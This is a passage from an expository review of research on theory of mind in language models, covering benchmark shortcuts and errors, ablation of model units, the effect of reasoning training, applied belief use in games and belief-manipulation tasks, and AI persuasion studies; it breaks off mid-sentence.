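Hu and colleagues would rather test the computation, because nobody could list every situation in which people reason about minds. This is hard in practice because psychologists don't agree on what people compute. People may apply a theory of how beliefs and desires lead to actions, imagine themselves in the other person's place, or judge directly from visible cues. Someone who only wants to know what a model will do may only need to test it on a wide range of unfamiliar cases, since a lookup table would soon fail on them.

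A model can answer correctly without reasoning about beliefs. It may have seen the test during training. Companies may also train a model on examples it previously failed, which Hu and colleagues call "training away". This improves the model's score without making its method more general. Or the model may rely on ordinary associations. If Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom, a model can predict that Anne will look in the kitchen because that is where forks usually are.

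Keller and Eisenmann mention the criticism that GPT-4 had probably encountered the tests that Strachan and colleagues used. However, Strachan's group also wrote new items for each published test, with the same logic but different content, and GPT-4 did not do significantly worse on them. It can't have memorised the answers to the new items, though it may have learned how stories of this kind usually go.

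New wording therefore does not rule out every shortcut. In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) recommend the approach of animal researchers, who try to rule out simpler explanations, such as learned associations, one at a time and build a case from many experiments. The paper also warns against preferring the simpler explanation by default. Premack and Woodruff faced a similar problem with Sarah, who might have been completing a familiar sequence.

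Harder tests can also make a model look worse at theory of mind than it is, because scores on more complicated stories depend more on memory, vocabulary and physical knowledge, such as what "transparent" implies. Written descriptions can mislead too. If a story mentions that Sam can't smell or taste what is in a transparent bag, a reader may assume the writer included this detail for a reason and conclude that the label must matter.

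Some benchmarks contain plain errors. Hi-ToM includes each of its 600 questions twice, with different instructions, and the audit by You and colleagues found that 138 of the questions have a different official answer in each copy. A model that always gave both copies the same answer could score at most 88.5%.

The same team also showed how much of answering a nested-belief question is record-keeping. They had a language model read each story once and record which characters saw each event and who knew that those characters had seen it. A short program then searched these records for the answers. On the prose stories, this method was right 76.6% of the time on average, compared with 55.2% when the models reasoned step by step. When the researchers gave the program correct records for a set of 90 questions, it answered all of them correctly.

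Nobody would say this program understands people, so its success means that nested-belief questions require only an organised search once the records exist. Writing the records does take some understanding of minds, because the writer has to recognise who noticed an event and who was mistaken about it. This is also the step where the method went wrong on the 90 questions, with 73.1% accuracy when the models wrote the records.

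### Switching off parts of a model

Researchers can look for separate abilities more directly in a model than in a person, because they can read and change the model's internal activity. *A Survey of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Nguyen, 2025) describes studies in which a probe, a simple statistical tool, identified a character's beliefs from the activity inside a model. When researchers changed that activity in the directions the probe had found, the model's answers about beliefs also changed. The model therefore contains information about beliefs that affects its answers, but these results don't show whether the same parts of the model also handle other tasks.

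Tsvilodub and colleagues looked for such parts in 20 of their models, using a method from brain imaging. They compared each model's activity on stories that require thinking about minds with its activity on control stories, such as ones about out-of-date bus schedules. They then selected the units whose activity differed most between the two sets, at most 1% of the total, and set their output to zero. For comparison, they also switched off an equal number of the units that had responded least.

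Switching off the theory-of-mind units lowered accuracy on both theory-of-mind and pragmatics tests. The table gives the size of each drop on the scale of the statistical model, and the last column gives its range of plausible values.

| Ability | Drop | How much larger than for the comparison units | Range for the drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory of mind | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.14 to 0.35 |
| Pragmatics | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.20 to 0.39 |
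| General language | 0.13 | not reported | −0.10 to 0.35 |

For a model that starts at 60% accuracy, a drop of 0.25 is about six percentage points. Only about one and a half of those points are specific to the chosen units, because switching off the comparison units caused most of the same drop. The loss on general language tests could have been zero or as large as the loss on pragmatics, and the difference between the two losses was not statistically reliable. The experiment therefore gives some evidence that theory of mind and pragmatics share parts of the model, but little evidence that those parts are used only for social understanding.

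Another test makes it less likely that these units are reserved for theory of mind. Switching off units found with the false-belief stories, or with stories about economic games, lowered object-tracking scores about as much as theory-of-mind scores. It affected other tasks, including reasoning by analogy, less consistently. Following a false-belief story requires remembering where things are and who has moved them, so some of the units may simply keep track of those details.

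In *How large language models encode theory-of-mind*, Yuheng Wu and colleagues (2025) changed individual parameters instead of whole units. Altering as little as 0.001% of a model's parameters, selected for their importance to theory-of-mind tasks, markedly lowered its scores on those tasks. It also made the model worse at locating information in a text and at understanding language in general. These parameters were closely connected with how the model keeps track of word positions.

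The errors of intact models also suggest problems with tracking. In HopToM, Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 4 often answered a nested question with a belief from a shorter chain. Such answers made up 75% of Gemma's errors at the fourth order and 50% of Qwen3's. At the second order, most errors gave the last-named character's actual belief, which was also the most common mistake among Arslan's five- and six-year-olds. When You and colleagues blocked the models' access to one paragraph at a time, shorter-chain errors usually depended most on the paragraph that supported the shorter chain, so the models were using evidence about a different belief from the one in question.

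None of these experiments removed a model's theory of mind while leaving its other abilities intact. The parameter study most resembles the case of WBA, who failed false-belief tests because a brain injury had impaired his executive function. The unit experiment is more like the three patients with damage near the left temporo-parietal junction, who failed tests about beliefs but also tests about an out-of-date photograph. In one respect the unit experiment is better evidence than a single patient can give, because the researchers chose what to damage and repeated the procedure in 20 models. But zeroing units can also disrupt a network in ways that have little to do with their normal function, as the losses from zeroing the comparison units suggest.

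Neither experiment tested for the opposite case, in which damage impairs abstract reasoning but leaves theory of mind intact. To show a double dissociation, researchers would have to find two sets of units in the same model. Removing the first set would hurt performance on belief questions much more than on matched puzzles, and removing the second would do the reverse. The puzzles would need to require as much tracking of objects and events as the belief questions do, because otherwise the first set might be another part of the model's memory for who moved what.

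## Whether training models to reason improves their theory of mind

In the third sense, theory of mind is separate from intelligence if improving one does not improve the other. This is hard to test in people, because no known training raises an adult's general reasoning ability by much. But developers can greatly improve a language model's reasoning by training it on mathematics and coding problems until it solves far more of them than before. Researchers can then check whether the model has also become better at working out what people believe.

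Reasoning models do worse than ordinary ones on some theory-of-mind tests and better on others. Their largest shortfalls may come partly from a limit on how much they could write.

### How developers train a model to reason

Developers usually train models to reason through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts the same problem several times, writing out its intermediate steps, and a program checks the final answers. Suppose 4 of 16 attempts are right, and a right answer scores one point and a wrong one zero. The average is 0.25, so the right attempts are 0.75 above it and the wrong ones 0.25 below. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make text like the right attempts more likely and text like the wrong ones less likely. The program doesn't check the steps, so a right answer scores the same whether the model reached it by sound reasoning, a shortcut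 or a lucky guess.

Ideally, researchers would give two copies of one model the same amount of extra training, one on mathematics and the other on something unrelated, and then test both on theory of mind. The available comparisons are less controlled. DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 on the same base model as its ordinary model V3, but their later training differed in more than reasoning. Alibaba's Qwen3 models can answer directly or write out their reasoning first. Both modes use the same parameters, so comparing them shows the effect of reasoning before answering, but not the effect of training the model to reason.

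### Nine models on three benchmarks

*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five reasoning models with four non-reasoning ones on three benchmarks. In Hi-ToM, models have to say where characters think an object is, including where they think other characters believe it is, up to four levels deep. In ToMATO, they have to identify what speakers in a conversation were thinking or feeling. In one conversation, Liam presses his friend Ethan to say what is troubling him, and the answer options for Liam's feelings include frustration that Ethan isn't being open and anxiety about raising a sensitive subject. ToMBench covers a wide range of mental states in short everyday stories.

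The table shows the percentage of correct answers, with the non-reasoning version first in each pair.

| Models compared | Hi-ToM | ToMATO | ToMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 69.4 → 54.9 | 78.2 → 74.9 | 76.3 → 80.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, without and with thinking | 55.8 → 48.1 | 70.5 → 64.8 | 67.4 → 72.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, without and with thinking | 58.6 → 68.0 | 73.2 → 71.4 | 75.4 → 77.5 |
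| GPT-4o and o3 | 60.7 → 74.7 | 82.2 → 81.7 | 79.7 → 81.8 |
| GPT-4o and o4-mini | 60.7 → 54.7 | 82.2 → 79.2 | 79.7 → 80.3 |

The reasoning version scored higher in every pair on ToMBench and lower in every pair on ToMATO, though sometimes only slightly. On Hi-ToM it scored lower in three of five comparisons. The gains on ToMBench were largest for some questions about beliefs, where thinking raised Qwen3-8B's score from 65.6% to 83.3%. All nine models date from 2024 and 2025, and their makers have since released newer ones.

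Gong and colleagues conclude that progress in formal reasoning does not fully carry over to theory of mind. They suggest that a model can check its intermediate results when working on a mathematics problem, whereas long reasoning about an ambiguous social situation mostly adds noise. The ToMATO results fit this explanation, but the results on the other two benchmarks don't. R1 fell furthest behind on Hi-ToM, which is the most formal of the three because its questions require little more than systematically tracking who saw what. The reasoning models did better on ToMBench, which is much closer to ordinary social life.

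### Did the models run out of room?

Gong and colleagues limited each answer to 2,048 tokens (short pieces of text) wherever they could adjust the setting. An English token averages about four characters, so the limit corresponds to a little over 8,000 characters. R1's wrong answers on Hi-ToM cluster between 8,000 and 10,000 characters, so the limit may have cut many of them off before R1 reached a conclusion.

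The paper and its appendices don't report how many answers reached the limit or how the researchers marked unfinished ones. The researchers read wrong answers and found real mistakes in them, such as updating a character's belief after an event the character had not seen. So cut-off answers are unlikely to explain every error, but they could explain much of the gap between R1 and V3.

In a follow-up experiment, Gong and colleagues made Qwen3-8B answer once it had spent a set number of tokens on thinking. With a limit of 1,500 tokens, its Hi-ToM score rose from 48.1% to 70.6%. This could be because long thinking leads the model astray, as the researchers believe, or because the model had been reaching its output limit before it could answer. Only a rerun with a much higher output limit could separate the two explanations. Either way, Qwen3-8B scored about 15 percentage points higher with some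 thinking than with none, so thinking helped.

Qwen3-32B performed best on Hi-ToM with a limit of 2,000 tokens, nearly the whole allowance. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model was thinking too much.

The researchers also tried stopping a model's reasoning when it was about to write "wait" for the third time, since reasoning models often use the word before they start checking or changing their approach. This also makes the model answer before it reaches its length limit. It raised a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on R1's output from 57.1% to 70.1% on Hi-ToM, but left Qwen3-32B's score almost unchanged and had little effect on ToMBench.

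Raising the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o3 from the lowest to the highest setting lowered its Hi-ToM score from 83.8% to 69.3% but hardly changed its scores on the other two benchmarks. If the 2,048-token limit also covered o3's hidden reasoning, greater effort would have left more questions unanswered. At both settings, o3 still scored well above GPT-4o's 60.7%.

V3's high score on Hi-ToM may also be misleading. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (Zhong, Lai and colleagues, 2026) found that a simple rule correctly answers 95% of Hi-ToM's questions, and 99% of those at the third and fourth orders. The rule is to answer with where the object was when the outermost character in the question left the scene, ignoring all other characters. A model that partly relied on such a rule would lose little accuracy at the higher orders. The table shows the two DeepSeek models' scores at each order.

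| Model | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | 65.0% | 60.0% | 63.3% | 60.8% |
| R1 | 76.2% | 50.8% | 29.2% | 19.6% |

R1 did better than V3 on first-order questions, and R1's long wrong answers became more common as the order rose. So some of the gap at the fourth order could come from V3 using a shortcut and R1 running out of tokens. The scores alone can't show whether V3 used a shortcut.

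### What the model thinks about

Removing the answer options raised R1's Hi-ToM score from 54.9% to 69.1%. Qwen3-8B's score rose from 48.1% to 62.9% with thinking, but fell from about 56% to 51% without it. Gong and colleagues found in the written reasoning that models given options often looked for reasons to justify one of them instead of following the story. People who answer the Eyes Test by elimination do something similar. However, considering 15 possible locations also uses tokens, so the options may have made the models more likely to reach the token limit.

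Hiding the options until a model had finished thinking helped on Hi-ToM but not on the other two benchmarks. This makes sense because a question about why someone nodded at a colleague has many reasonable answers, and the model may settle on one that isn't listed before seeing the options.

A simple instruction to reason step by step raised V3's score on Hi-ToM from 66.5% to 72.3% and the non-thinking Qwen3-32B's from 52.5% to 64.7%. (Gong and colleagues do not explain why both starting scores are lower than in the main comparison.) In older models, such instructions sometimes lowered accuracy. *PICTURE* (Jeon and Lee, 2026) tested GPT-3.5 on false-belief questions from ToMi, a benchmark of Sally-Anne-like stories. Its accuracy was 64.6% when it answered directly and 55.3% when it reasoned step by step. Accuracy rose to 83.5% when it was also asked what the character did and did not know,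 so the content of the reasoning made more difference than whether the model reasoned at all.

### Reasoning models on altered stories

Reasoning models look better in a smaller set of tests. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) tested GPT-5, R1, xAI's Grok-3-mini, and Anthropic's Claude with thinking on and off. All answered the first-order Sally-Anne stories perfectly, and only Grok-3-mini made a mistake on the second-order ones. Claude did equally well on the Strange Stories with and without thinking. On stories that require keeping track of several levels of belief and many details, it scored 100% with thinking and 92% without.

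The difference was larger on 14 new tasks modelled on Ullman's altered stories. In one, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, closes it and labels it "nike shoes" himself, then reads the label. Without reasoning first, Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains Nike shoes. When the researchers asked why, it changed its answer to toys, and they gave it half marks.

Four of the 14 tasks were hard for every model. In two of these, an object is on a piece of furniture rather than inside it, so a character who returns to the room should see at once where it has gone. The other two involve transparent containers. The table gives each model's average with and without these four tasks.

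| Model | All 14 tasks | The other 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude with thinking | 71% | 100% |
| GPT-5 | 68% | 85% |
| R1 | 64% | 90% |
| Grok-3-mini | 64% | 90% |
| Claude without thinking | 50% | 70% |

Claude's advantage from thinking came entirely from six tasks, on which it got full marks with thinking and half marks without. Claude seems to have often been able to find the right answer either way, but was more likely to give it first time if it reasoned beforehand. With only 14 tasks, the size of the advantage is uncertain. De Haan and colleagues think the four hard tasks require picturing the scene, which is plausible, but they did not test people on the tasks, and people had found Ullman's kind of alteration harder than he expected.

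De Haan and colleagues conclude that reasoning training makes models more reliable at theory of mind without giving them a new kind of reasoning. They rely on earlier work suggesting that such training mainly helps a model find answers that its base model could already reach. For example, a base model that solves a problem on 30% of attempts has a 97% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts (1 − 0.7¹⁰). Training that raises its success rate to 90% would make it much more useful, even though the base model could already solve the problem.

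They did not test this on theory of mind, and they propose comparing reasoning models with their base models over many attempts. Multiple-choice questions would suit that experiment poorly, because with 15 options, pure guessing would find the right answer at least once in 50 attempts about 97% of the time.

De Haan and colleagues also cite benchmark results from Hyunwoo Kim and others to support their view. FANToM tests whether a model can track who knows what in a conversation, and gives credit only if the model answers every question in a set correctly. GPT-4o succeeded on 11% of sets, R1 on 38%, and OpenAI's o1 on 28% to 38%. o1's score rose with reasoning effort, the opposite of what Gong and colleagues found for o3 on Hi-ToM.

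Kim's results on a reworded version of ToMi give less support to the claim about reliability:

| Model | False belief | True belief | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5% | 80.5% | 59.5% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 90.5% | 38.5% | 64.5% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5% | 28.5% | 64.0% |
| o1, high effort | 97.0% | 49.0% | 73.0% |

With more effort, o3-mini became nearly perfect on false beliefs but much worse on true ones, and its average did not change. It apparently became more inclined to treat every character as mistaken. On the false-belief scores alone, its theory of mind would seem to have improved greatly. By contrast, the true-belief score of OpenAI's larger model, o1, rose with effort while its false-belief score stayed high.

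### Current models

The newest OpenAI model in these experiments, GPT-5, is more than a year old. The HopToM results in the previous section cover later models. On fourth-order questions, extended reasoning raised their average score far above the best score for direct answers.

These are the deeply nested questions on which R1 did worst in Gong's study. Thinking therefore doesn't inherently harm reasoning about minds, even at the fourth order. The result also counts against separateness in the third sense, because the step-by-step reasoning that developers train with mathematics and code also helps models work out beliefs. But it can't show how much of the benefit came from the mathematics, because companies also train their models on much other material, possibly including stories like these.

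### Training on theory of mind itself

Researchers have also tried the reverse experiment, training models on theory of mind and then testing them on mathematics. *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used 3,200 questions to train small Qwen2.5 models (0.5 to 7 billion parameters). Some models learned by reinforcement and others by supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to produce the correct answer without rewarding it for reasoning.

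The training questions went up to the third order, but the models also improved at the fourth. After reinforcement learning, one of the largest models rose from 17.8% to 94.5%, about twice GPT-4o's score of 46.2%. Its performance on school mathematics problems did not change. Taken at face value, this is a very clear case of one ability improving without the other. (Fine-tuning reduced mathematics scores almost to zero, perhaps because the models had learned to give short answers without working.)

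The detailed results make it doubtful that the models learned much about minds. The smallest model's score on fourth-order questions rose from 23.8% to 85.8%, though its reasoning often just repeated the answer. Another small model's responses became 88% shorter while its Hi-ToM score nearly doubled. Fine-tuned models, which wrote no reasoning, did about as well as those trained by reinforcement learning.

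The larger models' reasoning was more useful. When Lu and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the best model's reasoning about each question, its accuracy rose from 30.5% to 91.8%. It was still 77.3% when they removed the last sentence, which often stated the answer. Since the answer may also have appeared earlier in the text, this is only moderate evidence that the best model had tracked the characters' beliefs.

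Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on different combinations of Hi-ToM, FANToM and another benchmark, ExploreToM. Scores rose sharply on the benchmarks each version was trained on. On OpenToM, which none of the versions were trained on, they scored between 57% and 62%, compared with 59% for the original model when it reasoned step by step. Training on FANToM's yes-or-no questions raised accuracy on them from 27% to 91.5%. It did not help the model list which characters in the same kind of conversation knew a fact, although a person who understood the conversations could have answered both types of question.

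Training on the first three orders of Hi-ToM also reversed the usual pattern, in which more nested questions are harder. The model got 73% of first-order questions right and 94% of fourth-order ones, which it had never practised. Zhong's rule could explain this, because it works almost perfectly on the most nested questions.

Zhong and colleagues audited eight benchmarks by asking a language model to propose shortcuts and then testing them on other questions. They also looked for superficial clues, such as the length of the options. Four of the eight failed, including all three that Sarangi and Salam had used for training and both that Lu and colleagues had used. Questions about where someone thinks an object is were especially vulnerable, much more so than questions about intentions.

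They then trained 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models on benchmarks that had passed. The table gives the models' accuracy on new questions from OpenToM and from MMToM, which combines text with video or images.

| Training | OpenToM | MMToM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | 45.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 83.1% | 74.3% |
| Reinforcement learning without written reasoning | 78.7% | not reported |
| Reinforcement learning with written reasoning | 89.1% | 83.3% |

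On OpenToM, training models to reason beat fine-tuning by about 10 points on second-order questions but had no advantage on first-order ones. On the conversations in ToMATO, its advantage was only about 2 points overall. Zhong and colleagues report that models trained to reason did better on unfamiliar benchmarks, unlike those in Sarangi and Salam's study. The quality of the training questions probably explains much of the disagreement. When Zhong's team trained the same model on ExploreToM, which had failed the audit, its score on Hi-ToM fell from 44% to about 35%, whichever method they used.

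These models were trained directly on theory of mind, so their gains show that reasoning helps a model learn it from good examples. A model trained only on mathematics might gain much less.

Another weakness is that models can often say what a character believes but still fail to predict what the character will do. *Learning Perception to Action Rules through Reinforcement Learning for Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2026) addresses this by using reinforcement learning to train models to write short rules that connect perception, belief and action. One such rule is that if Noor believes the pitcher contains oat milk, she will use it to make the latte.

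## Whether language models can use what they infer about people

A model can correctly infer what someone believes and still mispredict what they will do. Suppose a can of Pringles contains mouldy crisps, and Mary picks it up in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. Most language models answer correctly that Mary doesn't know about the mould. But when researchers ask whether she will pay for the crisps or report the mould, many models answer that she will report it. At least in this story, these models lack applied theory of mind, the ability to use what they infer about someone's beliefs.

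### From what Mary knows to what she does

Mary's story comes from Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, who had language models write 3,600 stories and kept the 1,147 that three human annotators all judged valid. Each story has two sentences. The first gives a hidden fact, and the second describes someone acting without knowing it. The stories avoid words like "sees" and "thinks", which could alert a model that the question is about beliefs. Each story comes with three questions:

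- Is Mary likely to be aware of the mould?
- Will she pay for the crisps or report the mould?
- She paid for them. Was that reasonable?

All three have two possible answers, so guessing would give 50%. The table shows how often some of the 21 models were right.

| Model | What the character knows | What the character will do | Whether it was reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 36.5% | 7.6% | 29.1% |
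| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

GPT-5 must have been right about the character's knowledge but wrong about their behaviour in at least a third of the stories (98.5% − 64.4% = 34.1%). People answered the three kinds of question more consistently than GPT-5 did.

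The scores for the last question are harder to interpret. Guessing would give 50%, so a model that scores 15% is answering a different question from the one the researchers intended. "Reasonable" is ambiguous, because buying mouldy crisps is a bad idea even if Mary couldn't have known about the mould. The question about behaviour isn't ambiguous in this way, so its scores are better evidence of a gap.

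GPT-4o's written reasoning about another story suggests what goes wrong. Emily has a venomous snake hidden in her toolbox, and her neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox to the community garden. GPT-4o wrote that the toolbox held a dangerous snake, so the neighbour would keep a safe distance and call animal control. Its reasoning didn't consider whether the neighbour knew about the snake, which in a person would be an egocentric error.

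Gu and colleagues tried several ways to close the gap. When they gave three models a general instruction to consider everyone's mental state, the models' scores for predicting behaviour changed by at most about six points. They also tried telling the models to think step by step, or adding to the prompt the question about the character's knowledge and the model's own answer. The table shows how often the three models then predicted the behaviour correctly.

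| Model | No help | Step by step | Reminded of its own answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.5% | 62.8% | 82.8% |
| Llama 3.1 (405 billion parameters) | 58.2% | 57.2% | 89.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 67.0% | 77.2% | 96.9% |

The reminder helped much more than general reasoning did. The models could evidently work out what follows from a character's ignorance, but often didn't take that ignorance into account unless the prompt reminded them to. Their problem resembles that of the patient PF, who could represent beliefs but had trouble recognising when to do so.

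More capable models are not reliably better at this. Larger models do better within a family. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 predicted behaviour correctly 38.5% of the time, about 20 percentage points below the largest version. But GPT-5 did worse than o1-preview, an older reasoning model from the same company, and no better than Claude 3 Opus, which does not reason before answering. GPT-5 is the newest model in these results, so the gap may be quite different in today's best models.

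### Predicting a partner and adapting to one

The models in Gu's study only had to predict what someone else would do. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that it matters more whether a model adapts its own behaviour to the person it is dealing with. They call predicting others "literal" theory of mind and adapting to them "functional". They consider most benchmarks broken because they measure only the literal kind. We can usually assume that a person who predicts an opponent's move will act on the prediction, but we can't assume this of a language model.

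Their simplest experiment was 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against an opponent that always made the same move. A win scored 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. They measured prediction by how often the model named the opponent's next move correctly, and adaptation by regret, the points a player loses by not making the best reply:

regret = sum over all rounds of (score of the best reply − score actually obtained)

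Paper is the best reply to an opponent who always plays rock, and it scores 1 every time. A player who chooses at random wins, draws and loses equally often, so it averages 0 and has a regret of 1 per round. The last column of the table shows the regret a model would have had if it had always played the best reply to its own prediction.

| Player | Opponent's moves predicted | Regret per round | Regret if it had used its predictions |
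|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.86 | 0.12 |
| Mixtral | 96.7% | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.08 | 0.04 |

Llama 2 predicted nearly every move but played hardly better than chance. Choosing the three moves equally often is the Nash equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, and it protects a player against an opponent who might exploit a pattern. But against someone who has played rock fifty times in a row, a player would do better to choose paper. Choosing zero in the guessing game is the same kind of mistake when the other players are likely to choose higher numbers.

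Riemer and colleagues are right that a high prediction score doesn't guarantee good play. But the experiment is weak evidence that these models had a theory of mind and failed to use it. The opponent had no beliefs or plans to work out, and continuing a long run of "rock" is what a text predictor learns to do. The simple program, which only counted how often each move had occurred, predicted the moves slightly better than any of the models. These models are also several generations old.

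### Coordination

Games between partners who can gain from each other are a better test, because each player has to consider what the other is likely to do. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), a textbook on models that take actions as well as answer questions, reviews this research and concludes that models cooperate readily but coordinate poorly.

One of the studies they describe, by Akata and others, used a game in which two players each choose between Bach and Stravinsky. Both want to choose the same composer, but one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. People who play repeatedly usually start taking turns, whereas GPT-4 chose its own favourite every round. When asked, it could predict what an alternating partner would do next, but it didn't use this when choosing. As with Gu's reminder, it did better when it stated the relevant fact first,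 in this case by predicting the partner's move before making its own.

A benchmark by Agashe and others tests language models on cooperative games, including Overcooked and Hanabi. In Overcooked, players prepare meals together in a kitchen that both can see. Language models matched or beat programs trained specially for the game, and they can do well by looking at the state of the kitchen and choosing a sensible next step. In Hanabi, a card game, players see everyone's cards except their own and help each other with a limited number of hints, which are useful only if the partner interprets them correctly. The specially trained programs had nearly perfect scores. The best language model, GPT-4 Turbo, got about half the possible points, even with added steps for reasoning about its partner and checking its moves.

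The benchmark also asked models questions about these games. The best model correctly answered over 80% of questions about the state of the game, but under 40% of questions about what the partners should do together. Here, the models were bad both at working out what the partners should do and at doing it.

van Duijn and colleagues consider three explanations for the failures in these studies:

- The model can't do the reasoning at all.
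- It can, but doesn't unless the prompt calls for it.
- It represents the other person's belief internally, but this representation plays no part in choosing what to do.

The results with reminders favour the second explanation for SimpleToM and for Bach or Stravinsky, while the wrong answers about joint planning favour the first for Hanabi. Testing the third would require changing a model's internal representation of its partner's belief during a game like Hanabi and checking whether its next move changed. Researchers have run this kind of experiment with written questions about beliefs, but van Duijn and colleagues know of none during play.

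They also conclude that neither larger models nor standard reasoning methods reliably improve strategic behaviour towards others. In one benchmark, the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 had similar social scores, and in Decrypto, a word-guessing game, reasoning models did worse than older models without reasoning training. The conclusion is a fair summary of the models studied, but most of them date from 2023 and 2024, so it is a poor guide to current models.

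### Making someone believe something

In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026), GPT-5 did much better than the other models at a task that requires acting on beliefs. The model has to arrange events so that Sally ends up with a particular belief, whereas in the usual Sally-Anne task it reads about her and says what she believes.

The model can send characters in and out of rooms, move objects and change their state, such as a minibar's temperature. The characters do as they are told and believe what they see. Suppose the goal is for Liam to believe that Ava is in the break room when she is in the lobby. The model could send both to the break room, send Liam out, and then move Ava to the lobby while he can't see. Harder goals involve beliefs about beliefs, or up to three sets of beliefs that must all hold at the end.

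The researchers tested six models on 600 tasks, of which 440 involved a false belief. They also wrote a question-and-answer version of each task, in which the model read a story that led to the same beliefs and had to answer every question about them correctly. The table shows the results for the false-belief tasks.

| Model | Passed by answering | Passed by acting |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% |
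| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |

Gemini was the best at answering questions and the worst of the four at acting, so a ranking based on questions alone would have been misleading. GPT-5 did about equally well at answering and acting. Two older and smaller Claude models passed 10% or fewer of the tasks by answering and almost none by acting.

Forty people recruited online did the same tasks using a drag-and-drop display. Their success rate was between Sonnet 4.5's and GPT-5's, and the difference from Sonnet was not statistically significant. The researchers excluded anyone who failed two easy practice tasks, which probably raised the human score. But each person did only 15 tasks and earned a flat fee of about £9 an hour, so they had little practice and little reason to try especially hard.

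GPT-5 passed 338 of 440 tasks by answering questions and 350 by acting, but its success at one was only weakly related to its success at the other. If the two had been unrelated, it would have passed both versions of about 269 tasks (338 × 350 / 440), and it actually passed both versions of 276. One possible reason is that a model that acts can choose a simple way to reach the goal, whereas a model that answers questions has to follow whatever events the story contains. Another, suggested by the researchers, is that GPT-5 may be better prepared for the acting tasks because companies increasingly train models to act.

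GPT-5's success rate also varied more than people's between settings such as a hotel, a hospital and a wedding reception. The researchers take this as a sign that models may lack a single general ability and rely on associations between words. But GPT-5's rate had a standard deviation of about four percentage points across settings, and with only 88 false-belief tasks per setting, chance alone could produce most of that variation.

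The study is good evidence that at least one model can use what it infers about beliefs, because the model had to control who saw what. It is weaker evidence about how models would deal with real people. A real person in Liam's place might refuse to leave the room, hear Ava in the corridor, or wonder why someone keeps moving him around.

### Predicting what real people choose

*Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) compared models' predictions with a large dataset of real people's choices between simple gambles. Suppose someone can have $50 for certain or a 60% chance of $100. The expected value of the gamble, its payoff multiplied by its probability, is $60. Under expected value theory, a classic model of rational choice, the person should take the gamble, but many people would rather have the certain $50.

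The researchers had models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, both simulate people's choices and predict them. In both tasks, the models' answers differed from people's actual choices and were closer to expected value theory. Such a model would overestimate how many people take the gamble.

People make a similar mistake when they interpret someone else's choice, because they tend to assume that the person chose rationally. Liu and colleagues used a second dataset to compare what models and people infer from others' decisions. The models' inferences were highly correlated with people's, although neither accurately reflected how people behave.

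In tests like the Eyes Test and the dinner-party film, the correct answer depends partly on what most people say, so a mistake that most people make would count as correct. To find out whether a model understands people better than people do, researchers have to compare its predictions with what people did.

The results don't show why the models make this mistake. They may have learned it from text in which people make one another's behaviour sound more sensible than it is. Or they may assume that people choose as the models do, an egocentric error that very intelligent people might also make.

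If models do project their own answers onto people, becoming more capable could make them better at predicting people's preferences but worse at predicting their beliefs. Bini and colleagues (2026) gave models from several families a large set of experiments originally designed to reveal human biases. Larger and more advanced models answered questions of preference more like people, but on questions of belief the advanced large models often gave the rational answer instead. These were the models' own answers, not their predictions about people.

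The mistake may extend to games. Priyadarshini reports in *AI models like ChatGPT and Claude overestimate how smart humans really are* that models in a newer study overestimated people's rationality in strategic situations. Such a model would choose too low a number in the guessing game. A short news report is weak evidence, but Liu's findings give reason to expect this result.

Predicting a group is also easier than predicting a person. Suppose that 70% of people take the certain $50. A model that forecasts exactly 70% has predicted the experiment's result perfectly. But without more information about each person, the best it can do for individual choices is to predict "the $50" every time, which is wrong for about 30% of people. A model could therefore be very good at forecasting the results of social experiments and still have little information about any individual.

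### Persuading people

Persuasion might seem a better test of whether a model understands the person it is talking to, because it involves real people and the model's score doesn't improve when it agrees with their mistaken ideas about one another.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, typically for about 14 minutes, and then rated it again. The human persuaders could win prizes of up to £1,000, or up to £10 if they were ordinary online workers. The debaters among them had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and they chose the proposals themselves. The table shows how far each group moved people's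 ratings, compared with a non-political chat.

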